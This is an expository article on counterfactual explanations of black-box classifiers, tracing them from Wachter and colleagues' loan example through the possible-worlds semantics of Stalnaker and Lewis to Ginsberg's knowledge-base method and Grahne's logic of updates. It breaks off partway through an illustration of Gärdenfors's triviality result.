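# Counterfactual explanations of black-box classifiers

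## What a counterfactual explanation of a classifier is

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for a decision to come out differently. For a computer program's decision, it lists changes to the program's input. For example, a bank's customer might learn that she would have got her loan if she had earned £15,000 a year more. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such statements as a new type of explanation for automated decisions, using a loan as its example. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) traces the idea to a 2014 article on why a program sorts a document into one category and not another (Provost is an author of both). The logic is older still, since philosophers had an account by the early 1970s of what makes a sentence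 about an unreal situation true. Current methods inherit both that account and a difficulty it left open.

### A loan and two applicants

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" or "reject". Features are the properties that describe an input, such as an applicant's income, and an instance is an input with a value for every feature. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, formally define a classifier as a function κ that maps every possible instance to a class and assigns each class to at least one instance. Their definition uses a finite set of features, each with at least two possible values, and a finite set of at least two classes.

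A bank might approve a loan if the applicant either has an income of at least $30,000 and debts below $10,000, or has a guarantor, someone who promises to repay if the borrower does not. The bank rejects Ana, who meets none of the three conditions, and approves Ben, who meets all three. If each condition counts as a yes-or-no feature, there are eight possible instances.

| Income at least $30,000 | Debts below $10,000 | Guarantor | Decision |
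|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | reject (Ana) |
| yes | no | no | reject |
| no | yes | no | reject |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| no | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| no | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | yes | approve (Ben) |

Ana has two counterfactual explanations, "a guarantor" and "higher income and lower debts". Applying either one to her row gives a counterfactual instance, a changed version of her application that receives the other decision. "A guarantor and a higher income" would also get her the loan, but the guarantor alone is enough. Fernández-Loría and colleagues exclude unnecessary changes by requiring an explanation to be irreducible, meaning that no smaller subset of its changes would alter the decision. Unlike Ana, Ben has no single change that would reverse his decision. He would lose the loan only if he lost his guarantor and also either his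 income or his low debts.

If income and debts are entered as amounts of money, each applicant without a guarantor is a point on a plane, and the classifier approves those in one corner. The edge of that corner is the decision boundary, where the classifier's decision switches. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would move an applicant across this boundary.

Anyone who can see the table can read Ana's explanations off it, but usually there is no table to see. A black box is a model whose outputs people can observe but whose workings are hidden or too complex to follow. As Wachter and colleagues point out, the internal state of a modern model can consist of millions of interconnected variables. Their proposal avoids this problem because a counterfactual explanation describes how the decision depends on facts outside the model, not the model's internal logic. Anyone who can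 submit altered applications can check the explanation by changing only the guarantor field and seeing what the model decides. This makes the causes of a program's decisions easier to establish than the causes of most things. However, the result applies only to the program. "With a guarantor, Ana would have got the loan" can be true of the bank's classifier even if a guarantor makes no difference to whether people like Ana repay.

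### Why, why not, and how important

Amgoud and Cooper distinguish "Why did the bank reject Ana?" from "Why did the bank not approve Ana?" An answer to the first identifies the key factors that led to the decision, and an answer to the second describes how the decision could be changed. A good answer to the first is that Ana has no guarantor and her income is too low, because those two facts guarantee rejection whatever her debts are. She doesn't need to fix both to be approved, since a guarantor alone would be enough and a higher income would add nothing.

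Counterfactual explanations also differ from rankings of features by importance, which are at least as common. LIME and SHAP are two popular methods that produce such rankings for any model. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's behavior near one instance and takes each feature's importance from its coefficient. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine an applicant who is denied credit and learns that income and loan amount mattered most in the decision. The importance weights don't show whether changing one of them would be enough to get credit, whether she would need to change both, or whether even that would fail.

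The loan example shows that even exact weights would not tell Ana what to change. To compute Shapley scores, we replace her answers with Ben's one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and count how often each replacement turns rejection into approval. The guarantor does so in four orders, income in one and debts in one, so the scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. (SHAP normally compares an instance with an average over many others; using Ben alone keeps the arithmetic short.) Suppose a second bank requires a guarantor and either the higher income or the lower debts. It also rejects Ana and approves Ben, and the scores are the same. But a guarantor alone would not get Ana approved at this bank, and neither would higher income with lower debts, whereas either change would be enough at the first bank.

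Many classifiers make a decision by computing a score, such as a probability of default, and comparing it with a threshold. A feature can have a large weight because it changes the score a lot, yet have no effect on the decision because the score stays on the same side of the threshold.

In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan, Tan and colleagues (2020) tested whether the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest were necessary (changing only those features can alter the decision) or sufficient (while they stay fixed, changes elsewhere cannot alter it). On three standard datasets about income and credit, they were often neither. On two of the datasets, changing everything except the top three features led to the other decision more easily than changing any of the top three. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning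 interpretability* (2026) reports a similar mismatch, in particular cases, for models that assess oil and gas prospects.

Some importance scores still carry what-if information. In a user study in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), people who had to reason about the effect of changing a feature did no better with SHAP scores than by guessing, but a number of those with LIME scores did well. This is roughly what one would expect, because a LIME score is the slope of a fitted line, which estimates how the prediction changes with the feature, while a positive SHAP score does not imply that raising the feature would raise the prediction.

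### When the "if" is false

"If Ana had had a guarantor, the bank would have approved her" is a counterfactual conditional, a statement of the form "if p had been the case, q would have been the case", where p is taken to be false. The material conditional of elementary logic, "if p then q", cannot capture this meaning, because it is false only when p is true and q is false. When p is false, it is true whatever q is. Ana has no guarantor, so "if Ana has a guarantor, the bank approves her" and "if Ana has a guarantor, the bank rejects her" are both true as material conditionals.

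No truth table can define counterfactuals, because one can be true and another untrue even when all their clauses are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of the singer Janis Joplin, a critic of consumerism. It is true that if she were alive today, she would metabolize food, but not that she would drive a Mercedes-Benz. The clauses about Ana are also all false, since she has no guarantor, no higher income and no loan. Yet it is true that she would have got the loan with a guarantor, and not true that she would have got it with only a higher income.

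A counterfactual "if p, then q" can be true even if q is false in some possible cases where p holds. For example, "if Ana had had a higher income, the bank would still have rejected her" is true, although three of the four rows of the table with a sufficient income end in approval. In those three rows, Ana has also found a guarantor or paid off her debts, which is not part of the supposition. Requiring q to hold in every possible case where p holds therefore gives the wrong answer for income, though it gives the right one for the guarantor, because all four rows with a guarantor end in approval.

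The philosopher Robert Stalnaker found a way to exclude those cases in *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968). He began with how a person decides whether to believe a conditional of the form "if p, then q". The person adds p to their beliefs as a hypothesis, makes whatever adjustments consistency requires, and sees whether q is then true. To get from belief to truth, Stalnaker replaced the stock of beliefs with a possible world, a complete way things could be. The conditional is true if q is true in the world where p is true and everything else differs as little as possible from the actual world. A selection function f takes the supposition p and the actual world w and returns a world f(p, w). In that world p must be true, and if p is already true in w, f must return w.

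David Lewis accepted most of this but not the assumption that there is always exactly one nearest world. Lewis (1973), in *Counterfactuals and Comparative Possibility*, used the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would both have been French or both Italian? Nothing need favor either answer. Lewis therefore considered a version in which q has to hold in all of the nearest p-worlds, so that "French or Italian" comes out true and neither half does on its own. Even this did not satisfy him, because there may be no nearest world at all. The bank's rule happens to illustrate his worry. It requires debts *below* $10,000, and if amounts of money were infinitely divisible, then for any debt under the limit there would be another under the limit and closer to what Ana owes. Lewis's final condition copes with this: the conditional is true if some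 world with both p and q is closer than every world with p and without q. (It also counts as true if no p-world is possible.)

For a classifier, the possible worlds are the possible instances. Lewis thought it hopeless to change one thing about the real world and keep everything else the same, since a Caesar who didn't cross the Rubicon would need different ambitions, different orders, or different psychological laws. On an application form, one can change a single entry and leave the rest as they are. Under Wachter and colleagues' definition, the output would have been different if certain variables had had other values "and all other variables had remained constant". They also search in the opposite direction from Stalnaker and Lewis, who start from a supposition p and ask what follows. Someone explaining Ana's rejection starts from the outcome she wanted, looks for the nearest instances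 that have it, and gets the supposition from how those instances differ from her application.

The phrase "all other variables" matters because an additional supposition can reverse the conclusion. Veltman gives an example in *Counterfactuals, the standard theory*: sugar would have improved the coffee, but sugar and diesel oil would not. In the nearest worlds where the coffee contains sugar, it contains no diesel oil, so those worlds don't show what would happen in the more distant worlds where it contains both. Similarly, the bank would have rejected Ana if she had had a higher income, but would have approved her if she had also had lower debts. At this bank, a further improvement never hurts an applicant, but with other classifiers a second change can undo the effect of the first. Suppose a light is on when two switches are both up or both down, and both are now up. Flipping either switch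 alone would turn the light off, but flipping both would leave it on. Two correct counterfactual explanations can therefore cancel each other out if someone acts on both.

Some philosophers don't accept this conclusion. They still require q to hold in every relevant p-case, but argue that mentioning diesel oil changes which cases are relevant. They then have to specify which cases are relevant, and several of them use similarity to do so.

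### Similar in what respect?

The analysis depends on which worlds count as near, and Stalnaker and Lewis deliberately said little about that. Stalnaker called the choice of criteria the pragmatic problem of counterfactuals and left it to context. Lewis answered the charge that similarity is vague by saying that counterfactuals are vague too, and that people manage to compare cities or philosophies without first agreeing on criteria. But he conceded that a counterfactual resting on comparative similarity "has no place in the language of the exact sciences", which is a problem for anyone who wants to program a computer to find one.

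Everyday overall resemblance, Lewis's first suggestion, gives wrong answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Kit Fine's objection. In it, President Nixon has a button that would launch a nuclear attack, and he never presses it. If he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles resembles ours far more than a world in ruins does. In 1979 Lewis answered with a ranking: first avoiding large violations of natural law, then maximizing the region of exact match with actual history, then avoiding small violations, with little or no weight given to approximate similarity in particular facts. Another problem arises when someone declines a bet on heads and the coin lands heads. "If you had bet, you would have won" seems plainly true, but it holds fixed that the coin landed heads, which is the kind of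 particular fact that gets little or no weight in the ranking. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases. Veltman's diagnosis is that we keep the facts that do not depend on whatever we have given up. This seems right, but applying it requires knowing which facts depend on which.

Ana may get different advice about the same rejected application depending on how nearness is defined. If nearness means changing as few features as possible, the nearest counterfactual is "a guarantor", which takes one change instead of two. But suppose she earns $29,500 and owes $10,200. Measured in dollars, she is $700 away from approval, and finding someone to answer for the whole loan may be a much bigger change. Wachter and colleagues note that philosophers have never agreed on how to measure distance between worlds, and they themselves often prefer to give people several counterfactuals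 rather than only the closest. Amgoud and Cooper observe that existing explainers formalize closeness differently. Matthew Ginsberg, an artificial intelligence researcher writing in the 1980s, defined it by which facts in a stored body of knowledge stay true, while most programs for learned classifiers use a numerical distance between inputs.

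## Ginsberg's method for computing counterfactuals from a knowledge base

Ginsberg's method works on a knowledge base, a stored list of statements that a program takes to be true and rules that connect them. To evaluate "if p, then q", it removes as few statements as needed for p to be consistent with the rest, adds p, and checks whether q follows. Ginsberg published three versions, all called *Counterfactuals*: a Stanford report (1984), a conference paper (1985) and an article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* (1986). He claimed, incorrectly, that the method yields the same logic as Lewis's semantics of nearest worlds. Critics also found that its answers can change when the same facts are written differently.

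### What the counterfactuals were for

Ginsberg's first use for counterfactuals was planning. Suppose someone wants to cross a river and has a boat without oars. "If I had some oars, I'd be able to cross the river" lets a planning program replace the problem of crossing with that of finding something to row with. Counterfactuals also explain why plans fail, as in "If the electricity hadn't failed, dinner would have been ready on time." An engineer could use a stored circuit design to check whether the output would change without a certain resistor, and a repair program could work out which part must be broken if a device behaves as it does. Ginsberg also expected programs to need a formal account of counterfactuals to understand ordinary language, because people use them so often.

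In one of Ginsberg's examples, a counterfactual explains a program's own behavior. A user asks why MYCIN, a medical consultation program, requested a clinical test, and the answer is that a positive result would have indicated a rod-shaped organism. Ginsberg used the example to show that a counterfactual can be informative even when its first part doesn't cause its second, since the test result doesn't cause the organism's shape.

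The computer scientist John McCarthy was not sure that planning needed counterfactuals. In a draft note, *The AI Uses of Counterfactuals* (1985), he observed that "If I get some oars, I'll be able to cross the river" is an ordinary conditional and serves a planner just as well. He thought counterfactuals were more promising for learning from experience. A driver who beats a train to a crossing learns little from surviving, but more from the thought that a second train on the other track would have been fatal.

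A program that reasons with counterfactuals also has to give up some familiar rules of inference. Ginsberg repeats Stalnaker's example about J. Edgar Hoover, the longtime head of the FBI. A Hoover born in Russia would have been a Communist, and a Communist Hoover would have been a traitor. It doesn't follow that a Hoover born in Russia would have been a traitor, because the second claim assumes he is American. For each new premise, the program has to return to the original facts and withdraw a different set of them.

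Ginsberg accepted the possible-worlds analysis but thought its notion of similarity "too vaguely defined" for artificial intelligence. The 1984 report splits similarity into three measures: how many statements change their truth value, how far each one changes, and how important each one is. The second measure makes sense only with more than two truth values. For example, going from "true" to "true by default" is a smaller change than going from "true" to "false". The 1985 paper drops this measure and uses just three values, "true", "false" and "unknown". Neither version can calculate importance, which Ginsberg thought depended on context, but his method provides a place to record it.

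### Caesar in command in Korea

Ginsberg's main example is a pair of counterfactuals from the philosopher W. V. Quine about what would have happened with Caesar in command in the Korean War. In one, Caesar uses the atom bomb, and in the other, catapults. Either sentence can seem right, depending on whether one is thinking of Caesar's character or his equipment.

Ginsberg's version has five statements and three rules. The first rule is that if Caesar is in command and ruthless, his side uses the atom bomb. The second is that if he is in command and has Roman tools, it uses catapults. The third is that it does not use both.

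1. Choose the sublanguage, meaning the statements that may change. Everything outside it keeps its truth value, and here that includes the three rules.
2. Change the premise, "Caesar is in command", from false to unknown.
3. Change other statements to unknown until the premise could consistently be true, and change no more of them than necessary.
4. Make the premise true.
5. Draw all the consequences, which may settle some of the unknown statements.

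If the sublanguage includes both descriptions of Caesar, step 3 can go more than one way. Ginsberg shows two.

| Statement | At the start | Keeping his character: step 3 | Result | Keeping his tools: step 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar is in command | false | unknown | true | unknown | true |
| Caesar is ruthless | true | true | true | unknown | false |
| Caesar has Roman tools | true | unknown | false | true | true |
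| His side uses the atom bomb | false | unknown | true | false | false |
| His side uses catapults | false | false | false | unknown | true |

In the first result, Caesar is in command and ruthless, so he uses the bomb. Since nobody uses catapults, he can't have had Roman tools. In the second result, Caesar is in command and has Roman tools, so he uses catapults. Since nobody uses the bomb, he can't have been ruthless.

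The choice of sublanguage in step 1 can determine the result. If the tools are outside the sublanguage, the only possible result is catapults, and if Caesar's ruthlessness is outside it, the only one is the bomb. If both are outside, no consistent world has Caesar in command, so both counterfactuals are vacuously true. If both may change, Ginsberg's construction picks one of the results without specifying which one. He mentions an alternative closer to Lewis that treats the results as equally near and accepts only what holds in all of them, which makes neither sentence about Caesar true.

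The same five statements allow a third result, which Ginsberg's table leaves out. Caesar is in command, he is neither ruthless nor equipped with Roman tools, and his side uses neither weapon. This result gives up both descriptions of Caesar but keeps both facts about which weapons were absent from the war, and no other statement could be kept without breaking a rule. So on the Lewis-like reading, even "he would have used one or the other" fails. Intuitively, we should give up the absence of catapults in Korea before we give up facts about who was in command. The construction can't make this distinction because it gives a cause and its effect equal priority.

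McCarthy objected to the example for a different reason. He called the catapults sentence "only a joke derivative from the first" and thought that any theory putting the two on an equal footing must be wrong. Ginsberg's method can prefer the atom bomb sentence, but only after someone has decided that Caesar's character matters more than his tools. The method encodes that judgment and derives its consequences.

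### The 1986 version

The 1986 article replaces the truth values with sets of statements. Jackson, in *Applications of nonmonotonic logic to diagnosis*, explains it using the river example. The knowledge base S contains four statements:

- I have a boat.
- I have no oars.
- I can't cross the river.
- If I have a boat and oars, I can cross the river.

A possible world for the premise p is a subset T of the knowledge base S that meets three conditions. T must not imply that p is false. The predicate B must not label T a "bad world", meaning a combination that the user refuses to consider. No other subset that meets the first two conditions may rank above T in an ordering of plausibility, which must at least rank a set above any smaller set it contains. Ginsberg calls the collection of these subsets W(p, S), and "if p, then q" holds if every T in W(p, S), together with p, implies q. These "worlds"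 are incomplete descriptions, so each stands for many worlds in Lewis's sense.

Suppose that B excludes nothing and the ordering is plain set inclusion. To add "I have oars", the program has to drop "I have no oars" and one of the other three statements, since those three together imply that I have none. This gives three possible worlds. I can cross only in the world that drops "I can't cross the river". In another, I have oars but no boat, and in the last, the rule about rowing no longer holds. The obviously true sentence "if I had oars, I could cross" therefore fails.

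To repair this, Ginsberg first uses B to protect the rule, so that every world without it counts as bad. He then adds a preference that treats losing the boat as less plausible than becoming able to cross. Only the intended world remains, so the counterfactual is true. Protecting the rule has the same effect as leaving a statement outside the sublanguage did in 1984. The preference is new, and a similar one could rule out the third Caesar by making the loss of a fact about the man less plausible than the loss of a fact about weapons. In both cases, a person has to supply the preference.

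### Finding a broken gate

Ginsberg tested the method on fault diagnosis, using a full adder, a circuit that Michael Genesereth had already analyzed. It adds three binary digits, two from the numbers being added and one carried over from the previous column. Its first output, the sum, should be on if an odd number of inputs are on. Its second output, the carry, should be on if at least two inputs are on.

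The circuit has five gates. X1 and X2 are exclusive-or gates, which are on when exactly one of their inputs is on. X1 combines the first two inputs, and X2 combines X1's output with the third input to produce the sum. A1 and A2 are and-gates, and O1 is an or-gate that combines their outputs to produce the carry.

The first input is on and the other two are off, so the sum should be on and the carry off. Both outputs are off, so only the sum is wrong. Genesereth replaced the statement that all five gates work with weaker assumptions, such as "if X1 is broken, the other four work". Under these assumptions, at most one gate is broken. Together with the observed outputs, they imply that X1 or X2 is faulty and the other three gates are fine.

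Ginsberg kept the original design description and treated the observed outputs as the premise of a counterfactual. Only the five statements that a gate works may be given up, while the wiring and inputs stay fixed. The smallest change that fits the observation is to give up either the statement that X1 works or the statement that X2 works. Ordinary logic implies that one of these gates is faulty, because two working exclusive-or gates would have turned the sum on. The conclusion that A1, A2 and O1 work is a counterfactual consequence rather than an ordinary logical one, and it holds because neither change requires giving up the statements that those gates work.

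Ginsberg weakened this second conclusion from the 1984 report, where he wrote that the other components "cannot" be contributing to the fault, to the 1985 paper, where he wrote that they "need not" be. The later wording is right because A1 should be off with these inputs anyway, so a fault that kept it from ever turning on would go unnoticed.

Ginsberg's method has an advantage over Genesereth's assumptions when two gates are broken. Suppose that with the same inputs the sum had been off and the carry *on*. No single broken gate could cause both errors, so Genesereth's assumptions would contradict the observation, and someone would have to write new ones. Ginsberg's method would return six pairs, each combining one of X1 and X2 with one of the other three gates. It searches for the smallest sets of faults that fit the observation, so no one has to specify their size beforehand.

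A set of suspect gates counts as "smallest" if no part of it would explain the wrong outputs on its own, so a pair can qualify even when a different single gate would also explain everything. Jackson gives a case in which the first and third inputs are on and both outputs are wrong. The possible diagnoses are X1 alone, X2 with A2, and X2 with O1. A1 is the only gate that appears in none of them. Ginsberg foresaw this and defended it, since it is normal to suspect several unreliable parts before one with a good record. Someone who disagrees can add a preference for single faults. The method can't detect a broken wire, because the user has ruled that out. It also needs a complete and consistent description of the device, which, as Jackson points out, seldom exists for complex equipment.

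### Whether the method matches Lewis's logic

To show that his construction was "formally identical" to Lewis's, Ginsberg relied on a result by the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors: a counterfactual operator has Lewis's logic exactly when it satisfies nine axioms. Ginsberg went through them one by one, using the reading on which a counterfactual must hold in all the nearest worlds. The ninth is the one that fails:

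*If "if p, then q" is true, and "if p, then not r" is not true, then "if p and r, then q" is true.*

For example, suppose a picnic would have been fun if the day had been dry, and that a dry day might have been warm. The axiom then implies that the picnic would have been fun if the day had been dry and warm.

An example knowledge base contains three true statements, a, b and c. The premise p can hold in only three worlds. The statement q is "(a and b) or c", and r is "not b".

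| World in which p holds | Statements it keeps | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a, b, not c | a and b | true | false |
| 2: not a, not b, c | c | true | true |
| 3: a, not b, not c | a | false | true |

World 1 is nearer than world 3, because it keeps everything that world 3 keeps and b as well. World 2 keeps something different, so it is neither nearer nor farther than the others. The nearest p-worlds are therefore 1 and 2. Since q is true in both, "if p, then q" is true. Since r is true in world 2, "if p, then not r" is not true. Adding r to the premise excludes world 1, the only world nearer than world 3, so the nearest worlds are now 2 and 3. Since q is false in world 3, "if p and r, then q" is false, which violates the axiom.

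Ginsberg shows that q holds in all the nearest p-worlds and r in at least one, then treats the conclusion as obvious. It would be obvious on Lewis's account, because the nearest worlds for "p and r" would then all be among the nearest worlds for p. World 3 shows that this need not be true of Ginsberg's nearest worlds.

The reason is that set inclusion gives only a partial order, in which some pairs of worlds are neither tied nor ranked. Lewis had studied such orders three years before Ginsberg's report, in *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals* (1981), which compares his approach with one by the linguist Angelika Kratzer. Kratzer's approach keeps as many true premises as the supposition allows and requires the conclusion to follow from every way of doing so. Lewis proved this equivalent to ordering the worlds, provided the order may be partial. The Stanford Encyclopedia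 of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* lists Ginsberg's ninth axiom as Rational Monotonicity. Removing it from Lewis's system leaves a weaker logic, due to the philosopher John Pollock.

Lewis thought this mismatch mattered less than one might expect. With finitely many worlds, a counterfactual is true under a partial order exactly when it is true under every way of completing that order. In the example, there are two cases. If a completed order puts world 2 at least as near as world 1, then world 2 is nearer than world 3, and "if p and r, then q" is true. If it puts world 2 farther away than world 1, then world 1 alone is nearest, and "if p, then not r" is true. The axiom holds in both cases. It fails under the partial order only because "if p, then not r" counts as false there when it is true under some completed orders and false under others. The mismatch therefore matters little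 for a program that reports one counterfactual at a time, but it does matter if the program draws conclusions from a counterfactual being false, as the ninth axiom allows.

By 1986 Ginsberg had added the condition that the ordering in the theorem must be modular. This means that if one world is nearer than another, any third world is either farther than the first or nearer than the second. Ordering worlds by inclusion doesn't satisfy this condition, but ordering them by the number of statements kept does. In the example, counting would make world 1 the only nearest p-world, because it keeps two statements and each of the others keeps one.

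The logician M. Suchenek, in a review for the database zbMATH, called the theorem false even with this condition. One objection is that an infinite knowledge base may have no best subset, in which case every counterfactual with that premise is true, however absurd. This resembles Lewis's worry that there may be no nearest world, and it does not arise for finite knowledge bases. Another objection, which applies to finite knowledge bases too, is that adding facts can make a counterfactual false. For example, a knowledge base containing only "the pump and the heater never run together" supports "if the pump were running, the heater would be off". If we add that the pump is off and the heater is on, one way to accommodate a running pump is to drop the rule and keep the heater on, so the counterfactual no longer holds. Protecting the rule from removal would preserve this counterfactual, but the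 method would still differ from Lewis's in general, because his worlds fix the truth of every statement, while facts can always be added to a knowledge base.

### The same facts, written differently

A more practical objection is that the result can depend on how the facts are listed. Suppose a lamp and a radio are both on. One knowledge base has two entries, "the lamp is on" and "the radio is on", and another has the single entry "the lamp and the radio are on". They contain the same information. But if the premise is that the lamp is off, the method removes only the lamp entry from the first knowledge base, so the radio stays on. It has to remove the only entry from the second, which leaves no information about the radio. Jackson (1989), in *On the Semantics of Counterfactuals*, objected that logically equivalent theories can have different counterfactual consequences under Ginsberg's approach.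 He blamed a confusion between proof theory, which deals with sentences and what can be derived from them, and model theory, which deals with the situations that make them true.

This dependence can be useful. In his discussion of Kratzer, Lewis noted that facts combined into one premise are kept or dropped together, while facts in separate premises can be dropped one at a time. The way facts are divided into premises can therefore express which ones matter, and he proved that it can express anything an ordering of worlds can. But whoever entered the facts into a database probably didn't divide them with this in mind.

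Adding every logical consequence of the entries makes equivalent lists identical, but it also causes the method to lose almost every unprotected fact. Someone with a boat and no oars can infer "I have no oars, or I have no boat", since the first half is true. That sentence is compatible with having oars, so one way of revising the knowledge base to add the oars keeps it. Once the oars are added, the sentence implies that there is no boat. The same argument applies to almost any other fact. Winslett (1988), in *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, states the general result that if the premise contradicts the knowledge base, only the premise, the protected statements and what follows from them survive.

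Winslett was criticizing *Possible Worlds and the Qualification Problem* (Ginsberg and Smith, 1987), which extended the method to actions. In one of her examples, a robot looks after a room with two ventilation ducts in the floor. Its owner tells it to put the television on one of the ducts, so it records "the television is on duct 1 or duct 2". The owner then asks for duct 1, and the robot adds "the television is on duct 1". When the owner asks it to take the television off duct 1, the robot withdraws the second entry but keeps the first, because nothing contradicts it. It concludes that the television is on duct 2, although it may be on the floor. The method makes the smallest change to the description of the room, whereas Winslett's alternative makes the smallest change to each possible state of the room, so its results don't depend on how the entries are phrased.

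Ginsberg was most dissatisfied with the choices he left to the user. He called the selection of what may change "heavy-handed" and wrote that "we have no method for choosing consistently between" the results that remain possible after it. A later experiment suggests that people do have preferences about these choices. In *Effects of Fact Mutability in the Interpretation of Counterfactuals*, Dehghani, Iliev and Kaufmann (2007) told 36 students a story about an overloaded lifeboat. The captain decides to search for a missing child, the crew finds her, and the boat sinks when she comes aboard. The students rated from 0 (definitely no) to 10 (definitely yes) whether, if the boat had not sunk, the crew would have found the child and whether the captain would have decided to search.

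As the researchers read it, Ginsberg's method gives the answer "no" to both questions, because it keeps the causal rules and traces the change all the way back. The students' average ratings were 4.5 for finding the child and 6.2 for the decision to search, so they were more willing to give up the event just before the sinking than the earlier one that led to it. In two other stories with the same structure, the difference was too small to be reliable, so this preference can't simply be added to the method as a general rule.

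## Grahne on updating a knowledge base and evaluating counterfactuals

Gösta Grahne's *Updates and Counterfactuals* (conference paper 1991, journal version 1998) presents one logic for changing a knowledge base when the world changes and for asking it what would hold if something were different. In this logic, a knowledge base implies "if A, then B" exactly when B follows from the knowledge base once it has been updated with A. Stalnaker's account of conditionals had started from a similar link between conditionals and changes of belief, but the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors had shown that the link leads to contradictions for another kind of change, called revision.

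Herzig (1998), in *Logics for belief base updating*, describes two functions of a knowledge base. ASK("the light is on") returns "yes" or "no" depending on whether the statement follows from the stored ones, and TELL("the light is on") supplies a new statement to take into account. TELL is much harder to define, because the new statement may contradict the old ones. Early systems rejected contradictory statements, which rules out counterfactuals, since their premises usually contradict the facts. With a better TELL, a program can answer a counterfactual question by using TELL to supply the premise to a copy of the knowledge base, then using ASK to check whether the conclusion follows.

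### A photograph and a robot

A standard example shows that there is more than one reasonable TELL. Someone knows that exactly one of a book and a magazine is on the floor of a room, but doesn't know which. They then receive the statement "the book is on the floor". If it comes from a photograph, they can conclude that the magazine isn't on the floor, because the room hasn't changed. But suppose they sent in a robot to make sure that the book was on the floor. The robot did nothing if the book was already there, but if the magazine was there, both are there now, so the magazine may or may not be on the floor.

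The photograph calls for belief revision, which means changing beliefs because one has learned more about an unchanged world. The robot calls for belief update, which means changing beliefs because the world has changed. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, observe that most changes to databases are updates, such as raising an employee's salary by 5%. They argue that the standard rules for revision, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985, need drastic changes before they can describe update.

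One of those rules, Preservation, requires people to keep all their old beliefs if the new statement is consistent with them. This gives the right result for the photograph but not for the robot. "Exactly one of them is on the floor" is consistent with the book being on the floor, so Preservation keeps that belief, even though the robot may have made it false.

### Updating one world at a time

An update treats each possible state of the room separately:

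1. List the worlds that the knowledge base K leaves possible.
2. For each one, find the nearest world or worlds where the new statement A is true.
3. Pool the results. Whatever is true in all the pooled worlds follows from the updated knowledge base.

If f(A, w) is the set of A-worlds nearest to w, then the updated knowledge base K ⋄ A is the union of f(A, w) over all the worlds w in K. Herzig (2005), in *On updates with integrity constraints*, determines which worlds are nearest using Winslett's measure, in which the distance between two worlds is the set of basic statements that are true in one and false in the other. An A-world is nearest to w if no other A-world differs from w in only some of the statements that separate the first A-world from w.

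The room has four possible worlds:

| On the floor | Nearest world with the book on the floor | "If the book were on the floor, the magazine would be too" |
|---|---|---|
| book only | book only | false |
| magazine only | both | true |
| both | both | true |
| neither | book only | false |

The knowledge base leaves the top two rows possible. In the "book only" row, the new statement is already true, so nothing changes. The "magazine only" row becomes "both", because that only requires adding the book, while "book only" would also require removing the magazine. After the update, the possible worlds are therefore "book only" and "both", so the magazine may or may not be on the floor. Revision instead keeps whichever of the original two worlds have the book on the floor. That leaves "book only", so the magazine is not on the floor.

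Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, shows that the same steps can also produce revision if worlds the person already considers possible count as nearer than any others. "Book only" is then the world nearest to "magazine only", and the pool contains nothing else. This makes sense for the photograph, which helps the person choose between worlds they already had in mind, but less sense for a counterfactual. If the magazine is on the floor, putting the book beside it would not remove the magazine, whatever anyone had ruled out.

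### The Ramsey rule

Stalnaker's test for believing a conditional, which is to suppose its first part and see whether the second then holds, goes back to a footnote that the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in 1929, as Günther and Sisti (2022) recount. In Bonanno's summary of the 1998 article, Grahne turns this idea into a pair of inference rules, one for each direction of the following equivalence:

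*B follows from K ⋄ A exactly when K implies "if A, then B".*

The rest of the logic is the same as VCU, one of Lewis's systems for counterfactuals. Grahne also proved that the combined logic is sound and complete, meaning that its rules derive exactly the statements that are true in every possible-worlds model.

The table shows why the equivalence holds. The counterfactual "if A, then B" is true in a world if B is true in all the A-worlds nearest to it, and K implies the counterfactual if it is true in every world that is possible under K. The update pools these same nearest A-worlds, so B is true throughout the pool exactly when K implies the counterfactual. In the example, "if the book were on the floor, the magazine would be too" is false in one of the two possible rows and true in the other, so K implies neither this counterfactual nor its negation. Likewise, the updated knowledge base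 doesn't determine where the magazine is.

Ryan and Schobbens (1997), in *Counterfactuals and Updates as Inverse Modalities*, give a more general explanation. For a fixed supposition A, we draw an arrow from each world to each of its nearest A-worlds. To check "if A, then B" in a world, we follow the arrows forward from it and require B to hold at the end of every one. To check whether a world belongs to the updated knowledge base, we follow the arrows backward from it and look for at least one that starts in K. The Ramsey rule only connects these two directions.

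Tense works the same way. "Everyone who was once president has a pension" is true at all times if and only if "everyone who is president will always have a pension" is true at all times. Ryan and Schobbens used this connection to translate Katsuno and Mendelzon's eight postulates for update into rules for counterfactuals, and many familiar rules for counterfactuals into rules for updates.

### Why the rule fails for revision

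Gärdenfors (1986) proved in *Belief revisions and the Ramsey test for conditionals* that revision cannot obey the Ramsey rule except in trivial cases. Lindström's *The Ramsey Test and the Indexicality of Conditionals* illustrates the proof with the weather in two Swedish cities. One person has learned only that it is raining in Uppsala, another only that it is snowing in Lund, and a third has learned both. Each supposes that at least one of these things isn't happening.

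- The person who knows only about the rain has no opinion about Lund, so the supposition is consistent with their beliefs. By Preservation, they keep the belief about the rain. By the Ramsey rule, they accept "if at least one isn't happening, it is raining in Uppsala".
- By the same reasoning, the person who knows only about the snow accepts "if at least one isn't happening, it is snowing in Lund".
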